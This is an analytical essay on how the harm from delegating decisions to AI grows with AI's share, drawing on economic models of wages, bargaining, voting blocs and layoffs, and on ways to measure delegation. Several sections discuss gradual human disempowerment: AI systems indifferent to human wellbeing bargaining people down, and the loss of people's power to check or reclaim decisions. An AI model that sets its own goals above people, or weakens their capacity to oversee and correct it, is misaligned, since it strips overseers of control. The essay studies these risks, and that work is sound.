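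Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital (machines, including computers), L the amount of labour, A overall productivity, and σ the ease of substituting one task for another. While labour is scarce, output is

Y = A[K^((σ−1)/σ) × Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ) × (1 − Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

The wage is the extra output from one more unit of labour. Automation raises the wage by letting plentiful machines take over tasks from scarce workers, which increases output. But it also crowds workers into the remaining tasks, which lowers the value of each additional worker. The first effect is stronger at low levels of automation and the second at high levels.

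One of Korinek and Suh's examples has ten times as much capital as labour and tasks that are strong complements (σ = 0.2). With A set to 1, their formulas give the following results.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| 70% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 99% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
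| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages rise almost sevenfold as the share of tasks machines can do grows to about 82 percent, then fall by 85 percent as that share grows another nine percentage points. A worker who judged automation by its effects on wages up to the 80 percent mark would expect the next step to raise them too.

In this example, workers lose the most when late tasks are automated, though not the very last ones. Wages level off once Φ reaches K/(K + L), here 10/11. Beyond that point there isn't enough capital to make use of further automation, so people keep doing some of the tasks that machines could do.

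More capital delays the fall. The fall would end when 50 percent of tasks were automated if capital equalled labour, and at 99 percent if there were a hundred times as much capital as labour. Wages therefore depend on how quickly the economy builds machines as well as on how many tasks machines can do. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages keep rising if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1 percent a year. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before full automation. In a third simulation, a burst of automation causes wages to collapse, but they start to recover around the ninth year because capital catches up and some tasks remain hard to automate.

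These results assume competitive markets, identical workers who can move freely between tasks, and a fixed list of tasks that new occupations only recombine. Korinek and Suh show that wages could keep growing if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as priest and judge. *Why do we need social singularity?* points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. In the example above, the fall would not happen if progress stopped at 70 percent of tasks.

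Counting jobs instead of tasks gives an even more convex curve. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), a job disappears only when machines can do all its core tasks. If machines can do a share β of all tasks, and a job's τ core tasks are drawn independently from them all, the job disappears with probability β^τ. For a job with ten core tasks, that is 0.1 percent when machines can do half of all tasks, 35 percent when they can do 90 percent, and 90 percent when they can do 99 percent. A small increase in β does ten times the average harm per unit of β. But tasks in the same job are often alike, so they may become automatable at about the same time. If all ten became automatable together, the probability would be β.

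The benefits of automation may also come late. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) compares production to a chain with weak links and argues that growth can't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of them. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Firms could therefore gain the most from automating the remaining tasks just when workers' bargaining power depends on those tasks.

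### A smaller share of a larger economy

Wages are an incomplete measure of bargaining power, because people can earn more while their work matters less. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do any work and computing power keeps growing. Computers eventually take over all the work that growth depends on. Wages stay above zero, and on average above their level before AGI, but no worker can earn more than the cost of doing the same work by computer. As the economy grows, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

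If computers do some of every kind of work, labour's share of income is h/(Q + h), where Q is the economy's computing power and h is the computing power needed to replace everyone's work. Labour has lost half of all income when Q equals h, 90 percent when Q is nine times h, and 99 percent when it is 99 times h. The loss is concave in Q, and the ratio of marginal to average damage equals labour's remaining share. Once that share is down to 10 percent, each further unit of computing power does a tenth of the average harm per unit. The approach to full automation may be the most damaging stage for workers, who have little income share left to lose after it.

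So far, a falling labour share may have raised pay. Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share of US income as stable for over a century, but Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, cite official figures in which it falls from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019. They estimate that a 1 percent fall in the US labour share raises the average wage by 2.4 percent, and that the decline accounted for about 16 percent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. They estimate that further automation would also raise wages in all eleven other industrialised countries they studied.

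This is evidence against the idea that every step of automation has hurt workers, and it fits the rising part of Korinek and Suh's curve. It can't show where that part ends, because the data stop in 2021 or earlier, and in Autor and Kausik's theory wages fall once labour's share drops below a certain level. Their estimates also assume competitive markets. If labour's share fell because companies had gained market power, Autor and Kausik would expect wages to fall too.

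Autor and Kausik warn that higher wages may not protect democracy if few people own the capital. They point to mineral-rich countries, which often have low labour shares and poor records of democratic freedom. Norway is an exception, and it invests its oil profits in a public fund.

### Bargaining with AI that no longer needs people

Being needed by AI systems may give people only limited protection. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models people and AI systems as two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources. Suppose the AI systems pursue their own goals and place no value on human wellbeing. Let θ be the fraction of their output they could still produce without people. Cooperation is then worth 1 − θ of their output, so they would give up at most that share of the resources to get it.

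If people need a share x of the resources to be as well off as before AI, trade can protect them only while θ is below 1 − x. The limit is lower if sustaining the human workforce takes more than x. In Mohseni's formula for wellbeing, x is 1/s, where s is how many times more productive AI has made the resources in human hands. With s = 5, people need a fifth of the resources, and trade can protect them until θ reaches 0.8. The next table uses s = 5 and sets wellbeing before AI at 100.

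| AI's independence from people (θ) | Highest wellbeing that trade could secure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 157 |
| 0.4 | 150 |
| 0.6 | 137 |
| 0.8 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 62 |
| 1 | 0 |

The first 60 percentage points of independence lower people's wellbeing by at most 20 points, while the last 20 percentage points lower it by 100. The curve is convex because Mohseni assumes that a unit of resources matters more to people who have few. This is a common assumption in economics, but the curve's exact shape depends on the chosen formula. The last row also leaves out anything people could keep without a deal. Mohseni accepts that AI systems able to get what they want elsewhere might leave people's resources alone.

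People can lose well before the limit. If the AI systems have enough bargaining power, people may end up worse off than before AI even when the systems depend on them completely. People may also end up worse off if several groups can supply what the systems need, because the groups undercut each other until each gets no more than it would without a deal. Only a group without competitors, or a coalition that controls the supply, keeps its bargaining power. The largest loss could therefore come early, when suppliers first start to compete.

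People have a second source of leverage if they can impose losses on the AI systems when bargaining fails. In the example, once the systems no longer need people, those losses would have to exceed a fifth of the systems' potential output for people to keep their old standard of living. As AI becomes more productive, a loss of fixed size becomes a smaller fraction of its output.

The share of decisions delegated to AI is different from how independent AI is of people. A society could let AI make most of its decisions while people still built the chips and ran the power stations. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much AI systems depend on people, as well as what they can do.

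### The power of a voting bloc

Voting offers a simple case in which influence depends on numbers. Suppose that one bloc always votes together, that countless small voters decide independently, and that a simple majority wins. The economists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a measure of voting power, which Shapley and the mathematician John Milnor extended to this kind of electorate. For a bloc with a share w of the votes, up to one half, it is

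power = w/(1 − w).

The formula follows from assuming that every level of support among the independent voters, from none to all, is equally likely. A bloc with 30 percent of the votes then decides the result whenever between 29 and 71 percent of the independents are in favour, which happens 43 percent of the time. A bloc with more than half the votes always decides the result.

| Bloc's share of votes | Power | Marginal ÷ average power |
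|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 1.4 |
| 45% | 0.82 | 1.8 |
| 60% | 1.00 | 0 |

If the harm is the independent voters' loss of power, it grows at an increasing rate until the bloc holds half the votes. The bloc's first ten percentage points remove 0.11 of the independents' power, while the five points from 45 to 50 percent remove 0.18. Beyond one half, giving the bloc more votes does no further harm because the independents have no power left.

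AI decisions could form a bloc if, for example, many shareholders let copies of one model choose how to vote on the same proposals, and the model leaned the same way each time. They wouldn't if each copy followed its own shareholder's wishes. The formula also doesn't apply to decisions that aren't combined by a vote, such as loans to unrelated borrowers.

Rival blocs can also check each other. Under the same measure, two separate blocs with 30 percent of the votes each have a power of 0.25, less than their share. If they merged, they would have complete power. Using models from different companies therefore helps only if those models vote differently, and the evidence on correlated errors suggests they may often agree.

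The convex shape depends on how the other voters behave. If a million independent voters each tossed a coin, their votes would nearly cancel out, and a bloc of just 1,000 would decide about 68 percent of the results. A bloc of 10,000, or 1 percent of the votes, would decide almost all of them. Nearly all the harm would then come from the bloc's first 10,000 votes, and the curve would be concave. Real voters share opinions and information, so their votes cancel out less completely, but a small bloc could still have great power over questions on which they are evenly split.

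### A harm that doesn't grow with automation

Automation can also do the same harm at every level. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model firms that replace workers who are also their customers. When one firm dismisses a worker, the lost spending reduces sales at all the firms. The loss of sales per automated task is

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w,

where w is the worker's wage, η is the fraction of lost wages that new jobs or benefits replace, and λ is the fraction of income that workers spend on the firms' products. With N identical firms sharing the market equally, the firm that automates bears only ℓ/N of the loss.

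Suppose a worker earns $100 a day, AI does the same work for $30, and λ and η are 0.5 and 0.3. Each automated task then costs the firms $35 a day in lost sales. With ten firms, the one that automates bears only $3.50 of this loss and saves $70 in wages, so it will automate any task that costs less than $66.50 a day to hand over to AI. As a group, the firms gain only from automating tasks that cost less than $35 a day to hand over. They therefore all automate too much, which costs their owners profits and their workers wages.

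The corrective tax equals the part of the loss that falls on other firms, ℓ(1 − 1/N). Here it is $31.50 per automated task. It is zero for a monopolist, which bears the whole loss, and approaches $35 as the number of firms grows.

The formula contains no term for how much firms have already automated. Each dismissed worker cuts spending by the same amount, whether they are the first or the thousandth, so total demand falls linearly and marginal damage equals average damage.

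The result depends on η being constant. If dismissed workers recovered 60 percent of their lost wages when few others were looking for work, but only 30 percent when many were, ℓ would rise from $20 to $35 and the harm would be convex. The model also covers only lost sales. Workers who lose political influence along with their jobs would suffer a further harm, which could have a different shape.

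### Keeping the power to change course

Counting delegated decisions may exaggerate how much influence people lose, because they can delegate most decisions and still control the ones that matter most. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Lower-level goals serve higher-level ones, and people can lose control at a lower level without losing it at a higher one.

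A city council might let an AI system make 10,000 decisions a day about bus speeds and drivers' shifts, while councillors still set the fares and decide which districts need a service. The AI would make well over 99 percent of the decisions, but the council would have given up little control if it could still change the system's goals or replace it. The share of decisions delegated is almost useless here for estimating the harm.

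Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise say that delegation alone doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep real decision rights, alternatives to the AI system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, similarly argues that even if AI systems controlled much of the economy, people could still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

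This is a strong objection to any harm curve that treats all decisions as equal, but control at the top depends on some of the abilities below it. According to Chin and colleagues, whoever is in control must be able to reset goals, find out what is happening, decide what to do and do it. They also need enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and the parts of the system must have compatible goals. A council that learned about its buses only from the AI system's reports might not notice that a district had lost its service. If it had also dismissed its transport planners, it might have nobody to run the buses while it looked for a replacement for the AI system.

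The harm could then stay small through thousands of delegations and rise sharply with a few more. If the council hears from inspectors, passengers and the AI system, it can do without one of them. But letting AI handle the passengers' complaints after the inspectors have gone would remove the last independent check, though it might add less than 1 percent to the number of delegated decisions.

People can also keep the formal power to revise rules after it has lost its practical effect. Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future in which elections continue, but politicians rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. People who never make these judgements themselves may lose the skill. They may still keep the power without using it for long periods if everyone believes they could use it, but nobody can be sure they could without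 an occasional test.

Even practised voters may need leverage to enforce their decisions. In Mohseni's model, laws protect people from indifferent AI systems only while the systems' dependence on people, plus the losses people can impose on them, exceeds the share of resources people need. Reliable enforcement could make a law last longer, but if the enforcer were another AI system, people would depend on that system's goals instead. If AI remained a tool, they would depend on whoever controlled it.

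Sienicki and Sienicki treat disempowerment as permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore their influence. By that standard, the harm from one more delegation depends mainly on how much it reduces the chance that people could take the decision back. Delegating a bus timetable may reduce that chance by almost nothing. Delegating the work of checking the AI systems could reduce it much more, even if that work makes up a tiny fraction of all decisions.

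## How would the cost of one more delegated decision change as AI's share grows?

The cost of one more delegated decision could rise, fall or stay the same as AI makes more of a society's decisions. Nobody has measured how total harm changes with AI's share, so the table below compares six possible curves, using illustrative numbers. Here q is the delegation share, the fraction of all decisions that AI systems make, and total harm at full delegation is set to 1. A marginal cost of 1 means that delegating another 1 percent of all decisions adds 1 percent of that total.

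| Harm curve | Cost at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concave, √q | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Linear, q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quadratic, q² | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Quartic, q⁴ | 0.0005 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| S-shaped | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Unknown tipping point, not yet crossed | 1.05 | 1.25 | 2 | 5 | 20 |

The S-shaped row uses the earlier logistic curve. The last row assumes that the tipping point is equally likely to be at any share and that people can see they haven't crossed it. If they judged the cost before any decisions were delegated, it would be 1 at every share. Several of these shapes have already come up in models of automation. Lost sales from layoffs give a straight line, spreading errors give a partly quadratic curve, and labour's falling share of income gives a concave one.

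The curves differ most when AI's share is very low or very high. At a 50 percent share, the highest cost is five times the lowest. At 95 percent it is about 180 times the lowest, and at 5 percent it is more than 4,000 times.

Convex harm is a reason to expect one more delegated decision to add little harm while AI's share is small. At 5 percent, the next decision adds a tenth as much harm on the quadratic curve as on the straight line, and far less on the quartic. Total harm at full delegation is the same in each case, so marginal harm that starts below the straight line's must later exceed it. A decision that is never taken back therefore does more harm as AI's share grows. On the quadratic curve, a decision delegated at 5 percent does harm at 1.6 times the straight-line rate once AI's share reaches 80 percent, which is sixteen times its initial rate.

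An analyst who doesn't know the shape of the harm curve can average over the possibilities. If the first five curves are equally likely, the expected cost of one more delegated decision is about 0.7 when AI's share is 5 percent, 1.1 at 50 percent and 1.4 at 95 percent. The linear and concave curves account for 94 percent of the expected cost at 5 percent, so the estimate at that share depends heavily on whether harm might be linear or concave, and hardly at all on whether a convex curve is quadratic or quartic.

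### Pricing the next decision from past harm

A simple way to estimate the harm from the next decision is to divide the total harm so far by the number of decisions delegated. This gives average damage, which is half the correct figure on the quadratic curve, a quarter of it on the quartic, and twice it on the concave curve. Late on the S-shaped curve, the average is also too high, by a factor of about 2.6 at 80 percent and almost ten at 95 percent. Before a tipping point is crossed, the average is zero.

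Knowing the average harm per decision so far still narrows the range of estimates for the next one. At a 20 percent share, the linear and quartic curves in the table differ by a factor of 31 on the harm from one more decision, because the table assigns both the same harm at full delegation. If analysts instead agree on the harm so far, the two curves differ by only a factor of four.

The three curves differ much more for large increases in delegation than for small ones. If delegating the first 20 percent of decisions did 1 unit of harm, delegating all of them would do 5 units on the straight line, 25 on the quadratic curve and 625 on the quartic. Past harm therefore predicts the harm from a small, reversible step much better than the harm from a large or lasting one.

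Using only recent harm reduces the error. Between shares of 10 and 20 percent, harm on the quadratic curve rises at an average rate of 0.3, which is three-quarters of the marginal harm at 20 percent. On the quartic curve, the same method gives about half the marginal harm instead of a quarter. But if harm takes years to appear, as a loss of skill might, estimates based on recent harm will be too low on any of these curves.

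### Trivial decisions first, weighty ones last

Harm per decision can rise even if delegated decisions don't affect each other. Suppose a society makes 100 decisions, the harm from delegating each one is proportional to its importance, and people delegate the least important ones first.

| Type of decision | Number | Importance of each | Share of decisions delegated by the end | Share of total harm by the end |
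|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 80 | 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Routine | 15 | 8 | 95% | 50% |
| Weighty | 5 | 40 | 100% | 100% |

If analysts measure the delegation share by the number of decisions, the harm curve is strongly convex. On the scale of the first table, marginal harm rises from 0.25 for trivial decisions to 2 for routine ones and 10 for weighty ones. If they weight the share by importance, the curve is a straight line and marginal harm is always 1. The harm is the same either way, so the curvature depends on how analysts measure the share.

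Delegating the most important decisions first would make the curve of total harm against number of decisions concave, and a random order would make it roughly straight. Delegating from least to most important produces a Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unequally people share income. This curve is convex unless every decision is equally important, so harm that accelerates with the number of decisions is weak evidence that delegations make each other more harmful.

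Both effects can occur together. If the importance-weighted share is the square of the share by number, and harm is the square of the importance-weighted share, harm rises with the fourth power of the number of delegated decisions. The two elasticities of 2 multiply to give 4, just as the elasticities of the links between emissions and climate damage multiply.

The difference affects how much to charge for delegating a decision. In the example, a trivial decision does 1 unit of harm even if people delegate it last. A flat charge equal to the average harm of 4 would be four times too high for trivial decisions and a tenth of the right charge for weighty ones. A better charge would be proportional to each decision's importance. The rate per unit of importance would rise with AI's share only if each delegation also made the others more harmful.

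People seem to start with low-stakes work. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). They tended to give Claude, the company's AI model, tasks that were easy to check, unimportant or boring, and to keep high-level design for themselves. But within six months, design and planning grew from 1 to 10 percent of their use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

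Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) finds a similar trend among Claude Code users in general. It estimates what the work in each session would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average estimate rose by 27 percent between October 2025 and April 2026.

The order can look different across a whole population. Anthropic (2026), in the *Learning curves* edition of its Economic Index, estimated the value of tasks on its chat service, Claude.ai, from the hourly wages of workers who do them. The average fell from $49.30 in November 2025 to $47.90 in February 2026, mostly because people asked more simple factual questions, such as sports results, and coding moved to other Anthropic products. Each person may progress from trivial tasks to important ones while newcomers keep adding trivial ones. The curve by number would then be less convex than one person's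 history suggests.

People don't always supervise harder work more closely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, but 67 percent on highly complex ones. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

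None of these studies measures how important a task is to human influence, that is, how much control people would lose by delegating it. A freelance price or a wage reflects what the work is worth to a buyer.

### How much do people delegate now?

Nobody has measured what share of a whole society's decisions is delegated to AI. The available figures count firms, conversations, text or actions, and most come from AI companies studying their own products.

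The broadest figures are for firms. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reports that 20.2 percent of firms used AI in 2025, up from 14.2 percent in 2024 and 8.7 percent in 2023 (OECD, 2026). The 2025 share was 52 percent among large firms and 17.4 percent among small ones. These figures cover businesses with at least ten employees and exclude financial services. A firm counts as a user whether one employee drafts emails with a chatbot or an AI system sets all its prices, so 20 percent of firms using AI doesn't correspond to the 20 percent column in the first table.

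The choice of sample also affects the measured rate of AI use. Inc. Arabia's *61 percent of SMEs use AI but 76 percent remain early-stage adopters* describes an OECD survey of 2,018 small and medium-sized firms. The survey reached these firms through online platforms, so they were more used to digital technology than most. Their rate of AI use was far above the official rates of 17 percent for small firms and 30 percent for medium-sized ones.

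AI developers' statistics describe how people use AI once they have it. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automated if the user asks Claude to complete a task, such as translating a document, with little or no further input. In September 2025, Anthropic found automation in 77 percent of business uses through its programming interface, compared with about 50 percent on Claude.ai. By February 2026, automation through the interface had fallen sharply.

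An automation share leaves out every decision that people make without AI. If people brought 2 percent of their decisions to AI and automated half of those, the automation share would be 50 percent but the delegation share only 1 percent. Many automated tasks also involve little choice. For example, the original text largely determines a translation.

Estimates of what AI could do are higher still. Anthropic cites a measure by which language models could in theory perform 94 percent of the tasks in computer and mathematical jobs and 90 percent in office and administrative jobs. These figures measure how much people could delegate rather than how much they do. Anthropic also finds that AI's share of a job changes when it weights each task by its importance and by how often Claude succeeds at it.

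The answer can depend heavily on the unit of measurement. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared use of OpenAI's agent, Codex, with use of its chatbot, ChatGPT, in June 2026, by number of users and by number of output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model writes.

| Users | Share who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | under 1% | 16.5% |
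| Staff of other organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | almost all | 99.8% |

Among individuals, a very small group of heavy users produces about a sixth of the text. But the amount of text doesn't measure how many decisions are delegated, because an agent might write thousands of tokens to carry out one choice that a person made, or a few tokens to reject a job applicant.

Measures of autonomy come closer to showing who is in control. Anthropic's study of agents examined about a million actions taken through the company's API. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of them, and only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible. In Claude Code, new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent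 of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, so they may have changed how they supervise rather than stopped supervising.

Those figures are reassuring about single actions but are less informative about lasting dependence, since a firm can correct any one of an agent's replies to customers and still lose the skill of writing them. Anthropic also had to rely on Claude to classify the actions and couldn't see checks that customers carried out elsewhere.

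The closest thing to a measurement of AI's share of decisions comes from Anthropic's study of about 400,000 coding sessions in Claude Code. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or the AI. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

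Even these figures don't give a single share, because the share depends on how much weight each decision gets. Suppose a session contains two planning decisions and eight execution decisions. If all ten count equally, Claude makes 0.3 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 7 of them, or 70 percent. If each planning decision is ten times as important as an execution decision, Claude's share falls to 44 percent. The sessions also cover only people who chose to work with a coding agent and exclude work that agents do without a person in the conversation.

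Anthropic's engineers and researchers said in 2025 that they used Claude in about 60 percent of their work, but most said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20 percent of it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Reading everything the agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff half their working week. Agents thus worked about 86 percent of the combined hours, but their share of the decisions could be different.

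Counting only who gives final approval would miss some delegation. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion article by a technology executive, gives the example of a recruiter who approves a shortlist that AI has drawn up. The recruiter makes the final choice, but the AI has already ruled out most of the applicants. The article recommends recording what a system ranked, filtered or set as the default, as well as who approved the result. Such records would help measure a delegation share, though someone would still have to decide how much of each choice to attribute to the system.

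### Studies that could measure the curve

Measuring curvature requires outcomes at three or more levels of delegation. Suppose researchers randomly assign offices to delegate 20, 50 or 80 percent of the same kind of decision. If harm follows the straight line in the first table, it rises by 0.30 at each step. If it follows the quadratic curve, it rises by 0.21 and then by 0.39.

Such a study would need to be large. Curvature appears as the 0.18 difference between the two steps, which is much smaller than the overall rise of 0.60 from 20 to 80 percent. Its estimate is also noisier, because it combines the random errors of three averages instead of two and counts the middle average's error twice. If individual outcomes vary equally at every level, detecting the curvature as clearly as the overall rise takes about 33 times as many cases per group. If 700 cases per group were enough to detect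 the overall rise by comparing two levels, detecting the curvature with three levels would take about 23,000 per group.

Comparing three levels of delegation can still miss an S-shaped curve. On the S-shaped curve in the first table, harm rises by 0.45 at both steps, so the three points look like a steeper straight line. A fourth group with no delegation would reveal the S-shape, because harm rises by only 0.04 between zero and 20 percent.

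Some existing data cover many levels of use but lack a good measure of harm. For its June report, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to records of how they used Claude. Overall, 68 percent said they were learning more with AI, and this share was about the same however much they automated. This suggests that heavier delegation doesn't reduce learning, but people were judging their own learning and had chosen how much to delegate. Anthropic accepts that the data don't rule out a loss of skill.

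Staggered roll-outs would deal with the problem that people choose when to use AI. An organisation could introduce AI to its offices in random order, raise each office's delegation share in steps, and compare offices at different stages in the same month. Wilmers and colleagues already follow the same employees over time and find that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Researchers could track mistakes and unaided skill in the same way, but without a random order they couldn't tell whether the tools caused a change or whether people adopted them when their work was changing anyway.

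A roll-out inside one organisation would also miss harm that affects everyone. If automation weakens the bargaining power of all workers in a city, comparing two offices there won't show it, because it affects workers in both. Researchers would have to vary AI's share across whole cities or industries, for example by giving AI to a quarter of employers in some cities, half in others and nearly all in the rest.

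Testing whether people can take decisions back from AI would measure a harm that ordinary performance figures miss. An organisation could switch off its AI system on randomly chosen days and record how long staff took to resume the work and how many mistakes they made. Recovery times of 2, 5 and 8 hours when AI made 20, 50 and 80 percent of decisions would suggest that recovery time rises linearly with AI's share, while times of 2, 5 and 20 hours would suggest a convex curve. These tests would probably understate the harm from a failure that affected everyone, because firms couldn't then hire skilled staff from each other.

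Comparisons across institutions could cover a wider range of delegation than most experiments. According to OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work*, the top tenth of firms by AI use generate 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms. These firms probably differ from others in many ways, including size, wealth and technical skill, so researchers making a simple comparison could mistake the effects of those differences for effects of delegation.

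Recent comparisons of companies don't give the share of decisions each one delegates to AI, so nobody can place their results on a harm curve. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who described few layoffs but reduced hiring. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of more than 20 companies, where workers supervised automated systems more and operated processes by hand less. The study found no consistent change in the skills that jobs required.

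The opposite gap would remain if governments tracked only how much people delegate. According to EconoTimes, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output and its role in major corporate decisions, cultural content and law. Most of these measure how much people delegate. A harm curve also needs a measure of how much influence people have lost, such as how often they can overturn an AI system's decision when they try.

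Researchers would have to collect both kinds of data repeatedly. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) suggest in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that studies over time might detect a gradual loss of control before the worst effects occur. They are writing about military systems, but the method would also suit a hospital or a tax office.

AI companies could provide the earliest data on high levels of delegation, since their staff already leave so much work to agents. Their experience might show how errors and skills change when people delegate nearly everything. It would show much less about bargaining power or shared knowledge, because these companies still hire from, sell to and answer to a society that delegates far less.
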